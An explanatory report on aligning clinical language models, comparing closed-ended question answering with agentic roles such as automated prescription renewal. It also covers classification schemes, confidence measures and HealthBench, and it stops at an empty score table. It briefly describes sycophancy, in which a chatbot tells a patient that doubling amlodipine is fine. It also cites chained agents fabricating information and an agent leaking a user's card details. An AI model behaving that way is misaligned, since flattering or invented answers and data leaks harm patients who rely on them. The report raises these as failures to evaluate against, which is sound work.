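# Language models in clinical care: what alignment requires of systems that answer closed-ended questions and of systems that act as agents

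## What clinical language models do, and what it means to align them

A clinical language model is a program that takes in and produces text, used by patients, clinicians or hospitals for medical work. Much of that work is answering questions. For example, a doctor might ask which antibiotic suits a patient with kidney disease, read the reply and decide what to prescribe. Other systems collect information directly from the patient through questions, look things up in the medical record, and carry out steps such as renewing a prescription. The same underlying model can do both jobs, but they differ in how much a person decides along the way, which changes what can go wrong and what a hospital or regulator has to check.

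### From predicting text to taking steps

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that estimates which word or word fragment comes next in a text. To write an answer, the program picks one likely fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which can draw on all the earlier text at once for each estimate. Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A roadmap for medical large language models* that this suits medicine, because the facts relevant to a clinical question are often scattered across several sentences or several years of notes.

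Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text, adjusting its parameters when the prediction is wrong. They repeat this over an enormous body of text that includes textbooks and journal articles, so the model learns a good deal of medicine along with grammar. But the procedure rewards plausible continuations, so the model can produce a wrong dose in the same confident prose as a correct one. Sha and colleagues note that nothing in the procedure guarantees factual or logical correctness.

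Developers then train the model on ratings of its answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Healthcare Stakeholders* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and they adjust the language model until its answers score well. Automated graders now supply some of the ratings. This step turns a text predictor into a system that answers politely and to the point. It also creates a problem that matters in medicine, called sycophancy. Because people like agreement and rate it highly, the model tends to please the user at the expense of accuracy.

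To adapt a language model for medical use, developers may train it further on clinical notes and research papers, or leave it unchanged and have software retrieve relevant passages for each question.

The model described so far only returns text. An agent is a model inside a larger program that supplies a goal, a memory and a set of tools. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, for example for a patient's latest potassium result. The program runs the request and adds the result to the model's text, and the model uses it to write the next request. The loop continues until the task is done or the program stops it. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a health app, "Am I getting more fit recently?" Without the user specifying any of the steps, the agent filters three months of activity data,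 calculates the average running speed for each week, and fits a trend line.

For their survey of 223 studies, Xu and colleagues counted a system as an agent if it had at least one of four features: repeated steps in which earlier output shapes later ones, calls to outside tools or databases, memory kept from step to step, or several modules with delegated roles. They excluded single-turn medical question answering. These criteria apply to the design of the whole system, so the same model can be part of an agent in one product and not in another. They are broad enough to include a reference tool that searches journals before replying, even if a doctor reads every reply and makes every decision.

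Systems that act in steps need safeguards that text-only systems mostly do not. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, list bounded permissions (limits on which actions the system can take), auditable records, ways to recover from errors, and a route for handing a case to a human. These safeguards matter because someone can catch a wrong sentence on a screen before acting on it, whereas a wrong prescription may already have reached the pharmacy.

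### Capability and alignment

Suppose a 58-year-old woman with high blood pressure takes amlodipine, a common blood-pressure tablet, at 10 mg a day, the maximum on the label. Her readings at home have been high all week. She tells a chatbot she wants to go up to 20 mg and asks it to confirm that this is all right.

Suppose the same model always picks 10 mg as the maximum dose of amlodipine on an exam, but tells a worried patient who insists on 20 mg that it should be fine for a few days. More medical training would do little to fix this, because the model can already give the correct maximum. Exams measure capability, which is what a system can do when conditions favour it. They can completely miss failures of alignment, the extent to which a system's behaviour matches what its patients, clinicians and operators need and have authorised, including in cases nobody foresaw.

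The word "need" matters in that definition. Ding and colleagues describe alignment as matching a model's outputs to human preferences, a common usage that follows from training on ratings. By that standard the chatbot did well, since the woman preferred to hear yes. But that answer didn't meet her needs, and refusing to discuss doses wouldn't have met them either. She needed to hear that 10 mg is the limit, that a week of high readings is a reason to call her doctor, and that chest pain or sudden weakness is a reason to call an ambulance.

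"Authorised" covers a different kind of failure. A system might correctly work out that she would do better on another drug, but prescribe it without the authority to do so.

### Whose interests

Several parties have a stake in how the system behaves, and they want different things. Suppose the woman's tablets are running out and a hospital offers automated renewals. She wants the tablets without losing a morning's work. Her doctor wants fewer renewal requests in the inbox but doesn't want to miss a patient whose kidneys are failing. The hospital wants to cut costs and avoid lawsuits. The developer wants to show a high share of completed renewals, and the insurer wants a cheap generic and no office visit. Usually a prompt renewal satisfies everyone. Their interests conflict when she mentions a new symptom and the safe course is slower and more expensive.

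The conflict is clearer in insurance. Ding and colleagues include payers, who examine a patient's records before authorising treatment, among the parties a model might serve. They also cite work on using ChatGPT to write doctors' requests to insurers. A model that drafts the request and a model that screens it could each be well aligned with its own operator, and the patient might still go without the treatment.

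Developers' interests depend on who pays them. OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for clinicians, is free to its users because drug and medical-device companies pay for it through advertising, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). The advertisers' interests can differ from those of the patient under discussion, though this is not evidence that the advertising alters the answers.

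In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), clear rules on liability were the top answer when physicians were asked which regulatory actions would increase their trust in AI. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of US adults consider it extremely or very important that a provider tells them about AI use in their care.

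### A short history

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and medical researchers soon began giving language models exams. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark and come with an answer key. ChatGPT reached passing scores on US medical licensing questions, and Google's Med-PaLM 2 then scored 86.5% on MedQA, a standard set of exam-style questions, well above its predecessor. Ding and colleagues treat such scores as a sign of promising medical knowledge, and the scores are evidence of little more than that.

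Researchers also turned to free-text advice, where the model has no answer options to choose from. Patients were already asking ChatGPT questions like "When or why can I take X and Y together?", with two drug names filled in. Long answers are harder to grade than exam papers, and testing has lagged behind use. In June 2026, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) observed in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that physicians were asking clinical AI tools millions of questions a week, while evaluators had still tested those tools mostly on hypothetical or exam-style questions. They built their own evaluation from 620 queries that physicians in 30 specialties had sent to OpenEvidence.

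In simulated consultations, the system questions a patient played by an actor or another program. Unlike an exam question, which comes with the relevant facts already selected, taking a history requires the system to work out which facts to look for.

The next systems were agents that work in the electronic health record, the database of a patient's notes, results, medicines and orders. Xu and colleagues describe EHRFlow, which breaks a physician's request into smaller analyses of the record, and TrustEHRAgent, which estimates its own confidence and declines to answer when the estimate is low. Their literature search ended in October 2025, and they concluded that most research on healthcare agents still used benchmarks and controlled tests. But in 2026 Utah began pilots in which AI systems renew prescriptions for real patients.

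Newer capabilities did not replace earlier ones. Baydili and colleagues prefer to describe them as converging rather than as successive generations, and the products now in use support this description.

### Who uses what in late 2026

Clinicians mostly use these systems for reference and paperwork. In the American Medical Association's survey from January and February 2026, 72% of physicians reported at least one use of AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The shares for particular tasks were much lower.

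| Task | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

These tasks typically end in a text for a clinician to read, correct or ignore, but they are not marginal to care. A study in *JAMA* followed the use of OpenEvidence by 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and that these clinicians sent 270 million queries in total. Just over half (51.9%) of the queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly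 treatment and management. Clinicians often asked about matters outside their own specialty, where a reference tool is most useful and where they are probably least able to spot a bad answer. Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, said that there is still little information on how this use affects patients. Growth has continued, and in November Vaidya's *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (2026) reported on a survey in which physicians' use had risen sharply over the year despite their doubts about accuracy.

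Patients mostly use general-purpose chatbots. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, which found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Among the users, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful and only 5% found it unhelpful. These ratings measure satisfaction, and a patient might rate inaccurate information highly.

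Many of these people never have a clinician look at the exchange. A March 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year later followed up with a doctor or other provider. The rest, a large minority, may have relied on the chatbot's advice alone.

The chatbots are also gaining access to more patient data. OpenAI announced a dedicated health service in January 2026, and in July it began letting US users connect their medical records and Apple Health data (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026), so patients can now include years of results with a question.

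### One patient, two roles

The woman on amlodipine illustrates the difference between the two roles. Her doctor has just prescribed simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, at 40 mg a day, and she asks a chatbot whether the two drugs interact. They do, because amlodipine raises the level of simvastatin in the blood and with it the risk of muscle damage. The US label therefore limits simvastatin to 20 mg a day for people who take both. A good answer includes this information, a suggestion that she call her doctor or pharmacist about the dose, and a warning not to stop the blood-pressure tablets in the meantime. The chatbot's role here is closed-ended because she framed the question, the range of good answers is narrow, and a person decides what happens next. Most doctors seem comfortable with this role. In the American Medical Association's survey, 68% wanted patients to use AI, at least sometimes,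 for questions about medicines and side effects.

Now suppose she never asked. Two months later her amlodipine runs low and she opens an automated renewal service. The system has an agentic role. Its goal is to resolve her renewal request, and it chooses its own questions. It asks what her recent readings are, whether her ankles swell, whether she gets dizzy, and whether she has started any new medicine. After checking her record, it renews the prescription, asks for more information, or passes her to a clinician. If it renews, the order goes to the pharmacy without a doctor looking at it first.

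The pharmacology is the same in both cases, but in the renewal the system has to find out about the simvastatin itself, by asking the patient or reading her record. A model that can describe the interaction correctly will still fail her if it does neither. She is in a hurry, and the developer may be counting completed renewals, so there is some pressure to keep the conversation short. If the system finds the 40 mg prescription, it can state the remedy, which is on the label. But its operator authorised it only to renew amlodipine, and changing the simvastatin is her doctor's decision, so the system should tell her about the problem and hand the case to the doctor.

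## Deciding whether a system's role is closed-ended or agentic

The two roles were easy to tell apart in the case of the woman on amlodipine because they differed in almost every respect. Many products are harder to classify. Some return a yes or no that takes effect immediately, and others plan a long series of steps but can't change anything until a doctor signs. A hospital that sorts such products by how "agentic" they sound will probably put some of them under the wrong safeguards, so it helps to ask several narrower questions about each one.

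### A checklist of six questions

1. Who frames the question? A doctor or patient may pose it, or the system may decide what to ask next.
2. How bounded is the answer? It may be a yes or no, a dose from a label, or a treatment plan with no fixed form.
3. Who acts on it? A person may read the output and act, or the software may send the order itself.
4. Who checks it, and when? A clinician may approve each output beforehand, have a short time to stop it, or look at a sample a month later.
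5. How long does the interaction last? It may be one exchange, or months in which earlier answers shape later ones.
6. Can anyone undo the effect? A doctor can delete a draft, but nobody can take back a swallowed tablet.

A system has a closed-ended role when someone else frames the question, the range of answers is limited, and a person decides what to do with the answer. It has an agentic role when it chooses its own next question or step towards a goal and some of its actions take effect without a person approving each one. Duration and reversibility affect how much damage an error can do before anyone notices, but they don't change the role.

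Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, also classify systems primarily by authority. They set a system's level by whether the software can execute an action and whether a person has authorised that action in the particular case. They use the system's influence on decisions, how far its effects extend over time and its freedom to adapt its own scope only as further description.

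*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates reversibility from approval: the design of the workflow determines whether a human must approve an action, while the chance of undoing it depends on the action itself and how difficult it is to roll back in practice. A doctor's signature on an opioid prescription makes a mistake less likely, but it doesn't make the tablets easier to recover. Reversibility also depends on the setting. A professor of medicine told Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), that a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where follow-up allows correction, but not in an emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible.

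### What the published schemes sort by

Researchers and medical bodies have published many schemes for classifying medical AI, but each of the main ones answers only some of the six questions. *Evaluating large language models and agents in healthcare* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 256 studies and divides the tasks into closed-ended questions, open-ended questions, image processing, and work by agents that combine several tasks. It uses "closed-ended" to describe the form of a question, such as multiple choice or yes/no. The simvastatin question would therefore count as open-ended if the chatbot replies in free text, even though the chatbot's role is closed-ended. This division helps an evaluator decide how to mark an answer, but it does not cover who will act on that answer.

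A bounded answer can still be hard to check. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, sort tasks by whether anyone can verify the result in each case. Counting dividing cells in a tissue sample has a set procedure for checking. Grading a tumour is only partly verifiable because expert pathologists disagree, so it may be safer to let the system route ambiguous cases for further examination than to force a grade. An unrestricted diagnosis or treatment plan can often be checked only by an expert working through the case again. For these tasks, Lu and colleagues consider the evidence too weak for a diagnosis to rest mainly on the system's output. For renewals, "Yes, renew" is a bounded answer, but a reviewer who sees only the "yes" can't tell whether the system asked about simvastatin.

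Other schemes classify systems by what they are allowed to do. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) defines four levels. A system at L0 explains what an MRI scan is. At L1 it extracts the list of medicines from a discharge note, and at L2 it advises whether a particular patient should have an MRI. At L3, the highest level, it gathers earlier results, drafts the order and queues it for a clinician's signature. The paper mentions agents that carry out pre-approved, low-risk steps on their own only as a future possibility, but Utah's pilots have already gone beyond L3.

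Liu and Liu's scale goes further, running from informational support (A0) and advice (A1) through human-confirmed execution (A2) to bounded delegated action (A3) and adaptive autonomous management (A4). They emphasise the boundary between A1 and A2, where the software starts to prepare actions that a computer could execute, and the boundary between A2 and A3, where it starts to execute them without anyone authorising the particular case at the time. The second boundary is the closest published equivalent to the line between closed-ended and agentic roles. Their examples only illustrate how to classify systems and don't show that delegated action is safe.

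The American Medical Association (AMA) sorts software by its output and the part that output plays in care, so that US billing codes describe it consistently. Under AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which its editorial panel revised in May 2026, assistive software presents relevant data without interpreting them. Augmentative software derives something new, such as a risk score, and autonomous software reaches a clinical interpretation by itself. The autonomous category has three levels:

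- At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician accepts or rejects it.
- At Level II, the clinician has a reasonable opportunity to stop the action before it happens.
- At Level III, the software starts the action automatically and continues unless a clinician intervenes.

These levels specify precisely when the check happens, but "autonomous" here covers more than agentic roles. An earlier edition, AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), listed retinal imaging as an autonomous service, although software that reads a retinal image and reports a finding has not yet done anything to the patient.

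*AI Agents Are Coming* (Schuster, Plessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes five stages for AI systems in psychiatry and psychotherapy, based largely on how long a system can stay coherent. At the lowest stage, a system can pass written tests of knowledge. At the next three, it can stay coherent for one session, for several weeks, and for a course of treatment lasting months with occasional supervision. The highest stage is complete therapy, including rare and extreme cases, which the paper describes as hypothetical with current technology. These stages measure what a system can do, which may differ from what it is allowed to do.

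Whether a system's role is closed-ended or agentic does not determine how dangerous its errors would be. Xu and colleagues rank applications from R0, where errors mainly disrupt administration, to R3, where they can cause immediate harm. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* treats risk as partly independent of autonomy, because risk also depends on how invasive the procedure is, whether it can be reversed, and how vulnerable the patient is. A program that books dental check-ups by itself may be much less dangerous than one that only advises on a chemotherapy dose.

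Two further schemes rank systems by how much humans still do. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has three levels, from assisted to fully autonomous. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) has six, from no AI to AI with no human involvement. The table applies each scheme's published definitions to one product, a system that checks the patient's record and drafts an amlodipine renewal for a doctor to sign.

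| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where the drafted renewal falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Form of the task | An agent task |
| Ye and colleagues | Permitted actions | L3, the highest of four levels |
| Liu and Liu | Authority to execute, and authorisation of each case | A2, the middle of five levels |
| AMA | Output and its role in care | Probably autonomous, Level I |
| Xu and colleagues | Severity and directness of harm | Probably R2, the second highest of four tiers |
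| *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* | Clinician's control | Level 2 of 3 |
| *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* | Human involvement | Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, "AI as a consultant" |

### Four hard cases

Suppose a prescription renewal service has each patient fill in a fixed form. A model reads the form alongside the patient's record and returns yes or no without asking further questions, and a "yes" goes straight to the pharmacy as a prescription. This role is agentic, even though the task has a closed-ended form, because the system alone decides whether to issue the drug to this patient. The role is narrow, and it sits at A3 on Liu and Liu's scale. The narrow scope helps because the operator can restrict the service to certain drugs and doses, but it doesn't help a patient whose form had no space to report a new medicine.

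A system that drafts orders for a doctor to approve may be built as an agent and take twenty steps to prepare each order, but its role is not agentic if the doctor really decides whether each order goes ahead. Liu and Liu require authorisation that is explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who approves forty drafts with one click at the end of a shift has not given that authorisation, and the hospital should then classify the system as if it sent the orders itself. This risk is realistic, since Ye and colleagues cite research on decision support in which users ignored suggestions or accepted them too readily, even when the suggestions were reasonably accurate.

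Suppose a man asks a chatbot at night whether his chest pain can wait until the clinic opens. It tells him that it can, and he stays in bed. The role is closed-ended on the checklist because he framed the question, the answer was close to a yes or no, and he decided what to do. But a purpose-built triage system that answered the same question would be an autonomous agent under the definition in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa. It would analyse a patient's symptoms without a clinician and produce a classification for someone to act on, with no mandatory human review beforehand.

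The two verdicts differ over whether the patient's own decision counts as a check. It is a partial check, because he can still call an ambulance. But he asked because he couldn't judge the pain himself, so he can't tell whether the answer is wrong. It seems best to keep the closed-ended label, record that nobody checks the answer, and require the system to be safe without a reviewer. The role becomes agentic if a health service builds the same answer into its phone line, so that "can wait" ends the call and books an appointment for Thursday.

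A therapy chatbot's role is agentic if no therapist decides what goes into the sessions, even if the chatbot has no tools for reading records or ordering drugs. Over several months, it chooses which subjects to raise, which memories to return to, and when to press the patient. In talking therapy the conversation is the treatment, so these choices take effect during the session, whereas advice in most of medicine leads to a treatment that someone still has to give or take.

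Schuster and colleagues note that fairly simple systems can have a lot of autonomy in dealing with patients. On their scale, a chatbot that stays coherent for only one session belongs within treatment that a therapist oversees, and a patient who relies on it alone for half a year is using it beyond its stage. They cite a survey of 2,000 people in Ukraine in which 2.8% had turned to language models for psychological support, compared with 3.9% who had consulted a psychologist or psychiatrist. A general-purpose chatbot can take on this role gradually. A patient may begin with one closed-ended question about sleep and end up using the chatbot for therapy, without the patient or the developer ever having decided to start it.

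### The role belongs to the deployment

In each of these cases, a hospital could change the system's role without changing the model. It could require a doctor's signature on the yes-or-no renewal, stop requiring one on the drafted order, or assign a therapist to plan and review the chatbot's sessions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, or how much an agent acts without the user's involvement, from capability, or how well it does on benchmarks. It notes that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. A high score on one may be a reason to consider a system for a more independent role, but it can't show which role the system has.

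One product can need several labels. Liu and Liu classify each pairing of a task with an action, within the workflow where it occurs. The same renewal service could send amlodipine renewals by itself, draft blood thinner renewals for a doctor, and only answer questions about opioids. A single label for the whole service would either restrict amlodipine renewals unnecessarily or leave blood thinner renewals with too few safeguards. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* similarly recommends thresholds for which actions an agent may run automatically, which need a clinician's confirmation, and which it must escalate.

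A vendor therefore can't settle the classification in advance. The hospital has to classify the system, and has to do so again when the workflow changes, even if the software stays the same. For example, an administrator who switches on automatic sending to clear a holiday backlog has changed the system's role.

The model itself is also worth judging, because its medical knowledge and its tendency to please the user carry over to every deployment. A model that loses track of long conversations should not conduct them. Capability therefore limits the roles worth considering, but it is not a reason to choose the most independent one. Liu and Liu point out that advice or human-confirmed execution may remain the appropriate level of independence.

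### Whether "agentic" is too loose a word to govern by

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that people in healthcare don't agree on what "agentic" means. Between August and December 2025 they interviewed 20 people in the United States who develop, introduce or use healthcare AI. Developers tended to mean planning, memory and tool use, while clinicians and the people who install these systems meant only automating a workflow with fixed steps. One interviewee called the term "kind of a buzzword", and another refused to apply it to most current products because they do only one task well.

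Published definitions vary just as much. Xu and colleagues counted a system as an agent if it had any one of four features. Baydili and colleagues require an explicit goal, planning, memory, a choice of tools or actions, and adaptation to intermediate results, and they say that having several agents or using outside tools is not enough on its own. Lu and colleagues warn against relying on the label, citing a "multi-agent" program for selecting features in metabolic data that doesn't plan, call tools or look anything up while it works on a case. In the scale that ends with "AI as an agent", "agent" means that no human takes part, whereas for Ye and colleagues an agent works under a clinician's supervision.

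The confusion causes practical problems. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe developers who call their system just a tool, hospitals that point to the vendor's promises of autonomy, and clinicians who are liable either way. A rule written for "agentic AI" would give vendors a reason to remove the term from their marketing without changing their systems.

The interviews are limited as evidence because most participants worked in academic medical centres, technology companies or research institutions, and few were front-line clinicians with little exposure to AI. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues also acknowledge that asking participants to define the word may have led them to engage with a term some don't use in their everyday work. Their finding that no fully autonomous system existed in clinical settings (one participant called current systems "0% autonomous") also predates the Utah pilots.

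The objection is right about the word "agentic", but a regulator or hospital can do without it. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues propose that developers disclose the level of autonomy at which a system is designed to operate, rather than the level advertised, and demonstrate its abilities under the oversight it will have in use. Using Liu and Liu's criteria, an auditor can check the settings and logs to see whether the system can send an order without a clinician's approval, and whether someone approved a particular order. People who disagree about the meaning of "agentic" can still agree on the answers, and a hospital should publish those answers, not just the label. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* similarly recommends reporting clinical robots' autonomy on four separate dimensions, because a single label can hide important differences in oversight.

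People may still disagree about how to classify a system. AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that after the AMA's categories had been in use for more than four years, feedback showed that applicants and reviewers still needed clearer boundaries, particularly between assistive and augmentative software. The panel had nonetheless used the categories to accept 43 codes, so an imperfect scheme can still be useful. Liu and Liu's scale is newer, and they call for independent evaluation of whether different people classify systems the same way when using it. Agreement on classification still wouldn't settle how much oversight a system needs, because existing governance frameworks don't clearly define how human oversight should increase with autonomy, according to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*.

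### Which requirements carry over and which are new

When a hospital moves a system from a closed-ended to an agentic role, all the earlier requirements still apply. Ye and colleagues describe the problems as cumulative, with those left unresolved at one level carrying over to the levels above. Many of these problems also get harder, because later steps build on earlier ones. If each step of a ten-step task is correct 98% of the time, and errors are independent and uncorrected, the whole task comes out right only about 82% of the time. Errors in real systems are often not independent. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research in which agents that rarely fabricated information when working alone did so at rates approaching 14% when linked together, because early mistakes forced later agents to invent information.

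Most of the new requirements cover things a person used to do without anyone having to specify them. A doctor who reads a correct answer and then writes the prescription also picks the right patient from the list, knows what she is allowed to prescribe, and notices if the pharmacy calls back. An agent can reason correctly and still fail to carry out the action. Ye and colleagues report that many of agents' actions in health records fail because the agent sends an invalid request to the database.

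The end result also doesn't always show what an agent did along the way. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a benchmark that gave a score of zero both to an agent that declined to answer and to one that leaked a user's credit card details. A hospital therefore has to set requirements for the agent's steps as well as the outcome.

| Requirement | Status | In a closed-ended role | In an agentic role |
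| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical accuracy | Carries over | The answer is correct | Each step that relies on a medical fact is correct |
| Fidelity to sources | Carries over | The answer matches the record or guideline behind it | So does every result that the system passes to a later step |
| Calibration and abstention | Carries over | The system says when it is unsure or lacks information | It also stops, asks or hands over before it acts |
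| Consistency | Carries over | Rewording the question doesn't change the advice | Rewording doesn't change the action |
| Fairness | Carries over | Similar patients get similar advice | They also get similar questions, actions and access to a clinician |
| Resistance to sycophancy | Carries over | The system keeps to the right answer under pressure | It also keeps within its authority under pressure |
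| Privacy | Carries over | The system protects what the user submits | It also opens only the records that the task needs |
| Gathering the facts | New | The person asking supplies them | The system asks for or looks up what the decision depends on |
| Correct use of tools | New | A person places the order | Each request names the right patient, drug and dose |
| Limits on permissions | New | The person's own authority sets the limits | The software blocks any action outside the list that the operator has authorised |
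| Approval thresholds | New | A person approves the advice by acting on it | The operator sets which actions run automatically, need confirmation or go to a clinician |
| Escalation | New | The answer tells the person to seek care | The case reaches a clinician who is available to take it |
| Record of actions | New | The clinician documents the decision | A log shows the data, tools and approvals behind each action |
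| Recovery | New | A person can ignore a bad answer | Staff can cancel an action, trace who it affected and suspend the system |

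## Testing a closed-ended system: accuracy, confidence and declining to answer

When the woman on amlodipine asks whether it interacts with simvastatin, the reply "Yes, amlodipine raises the level of simvastatin" is true but inadequate, because it leaves out the dose limit and what she should do about it. She has little else to go on, so the answer should be complete as well as correct. The system should also indicate honestly how sure it is, and decline to answer when it doesn't have the information it needs.

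Sometimes the system lacks a fact about the patient. It can't judge whether the patient's simvastatin dose is too high without knowing the dose, so it should ask for it. An evaluator can test this by deleting the dose from the question. At other times the question contains everything necessary, but the system can't reliably answer it. To test for that, the evaluator needs a confidence figure for each answer. A developer can get one by asking the model to state a percentage, by reading the probability the model assigns to its answer, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree.

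### Three measures of confidence

Suppose a system answers $N$ questions. For question $i$, let $c_i$ be its confidence, between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

**Expected calibration error** measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. The evaluator sorts the answers into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ with similar confidence (for example 80–90%), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

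$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

**The Brier score** is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and a confident wrong answer costs the most:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

**The risk-coverage curve** shows what happens if the system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold $t$. Coverage is the share of questions it still answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers:

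$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{|\{i : c_i \ge t\}|}{N}, \qquad \text{risk}(t) = \frac{|\{i : c_i \ge t,\ y_i = 0\}|}{|\{i : c_i \ge t\}|}$$

The evaluator plots risk against coverage for every value of $t$. If the system is less confident when it is wrong, risk falls as coverage falls.

Suppose three systems each answer 1,000 questions and get 100 wrong. System A states 90% confidence every time. Systems B and C are less confident about the same 200 answers than about the rest, and those 200 include 70 of the 100 errors. Withholding them leaves each system with 30 wrong answers in 800, or 3.75%.

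| System | Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Error rate after withholding 200 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% for all answers | 0 | 0.090 | About 10% |
| B | 96.25% for 800 answers, 65% for 200 | 0 | 0.074 | 3.75% |
| C | 99% for 800 answers, 95% for 200 | 0.082 | 0.093 | 3.75% |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify which answers to withhold. System C is overconfident, but it ranks its answers as well as B does, so a hospital could use that ranking to decide which ones to withhold. The hospital should not show C's percentages to patients, because a patient who reads "95%" next to an answer from a group that is right 65% of the time will trust it too much. No single measure detects both problems, so an evaluator should report at least the calibration error and the curve.

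Ye and colleagues warn that expected calibration error depends on how the evaluator groups the answers and can rank models in the wrong order. They add that single-number summaries of risk-coverage curves are hard to compare across tasks.

### What the unanswered patients lose

The fall from 10% to 3.75% applies only to the people who got an answer. Of the 200 withheld answers, 130 were right, so the system withheld nearly two correct answers for every wrong one. A developer who reports the 3.75% should therefore also report the 80% coverage.

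Whether this trade is worth making depends on the stakes. If a right answer does the patient good $b$ compared with no answer, and a wrong one does harm $h$, then answering with a probability $p$ of being right does more good than harm on average when $pb > (1-p)h$. For the 200 doubtful answers, $p$ is 0.65, so answering is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about 1.9 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may well be true of a question about taking a tablet with food but probably isn't of one about doubling a dose, so a single threshold would be too strict for some questions and too lax for others.

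The value of $b$ also depends on what else the patient can do. Someone with a pharmacist down the road loses ten minutes when the system declines, but someone with chest pain at night may take "I can't answer that" as a reason to go back to bed. Even a refusal should therefore include where to get help and how soon. The 200 may also not be a random sample. If the system is less confident about rare diseases, or about messages in hesitant English, those patients will get fewer answers. An evaluator should break down coverage by patient group, because this won't be visible in the average error rate.

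### Exam questions

These measures work best on exams, because every question has one right answer. Exams also present all the necessary information upfront and require the model to choose from a fixed list, as Lacerda, Pappa and colleagues point out in *Evaluation of Medical Large Language Models*. Scores on such tests are now very high. For example, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a score of 95.0% by a combination of models on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts.

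A model can pick the right option partly by recognising a familiar pattern. Bedi and colleagues tested for this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They took exam-style questions from MedQA, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", and kept the questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. The medical content was the same, but accuracy fell for all six models, from roughly 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, to nearly 40 for the weakest model. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the better result for the reasoning models suggests that newer models would lose less. The test is still worth running on any new system, because when a doctor's question rests on a wrong assumption, the doctor needs the model to do something close to rejecting every option.

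Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which models gave different answers after small changes to the formatting or the order of the options. They recommend reporting the range of scores across several prompt formats.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to grade free-text replies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped write 5,000 realistic health conversations and the criteria for judging replies. A criterion might give points for telling the user to call an ambulance, or deduct them for a wrong dose. A grading model, originally GPT-4.1, checks which of the 48,562 criteria each reply meets, and the score is the share of available points the replies earn. Unlike an exam, this scoring penalises an answer that is true but incomplete.

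When HealthBench launched, GPT-4o scored 32% on it and o3 scored 60%, according to LLM Stats' *HealthBench Consensus*. The HealthBench Hard subset contains difficult conversations, and the best score on it at launch was 32%. The HealthBench Consensus subset tests 34 especially important behaviours on which physicians agreed. A later test, HealthBench Professional, covers questions from clinicians. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as corrected on September 22, 2026.

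| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
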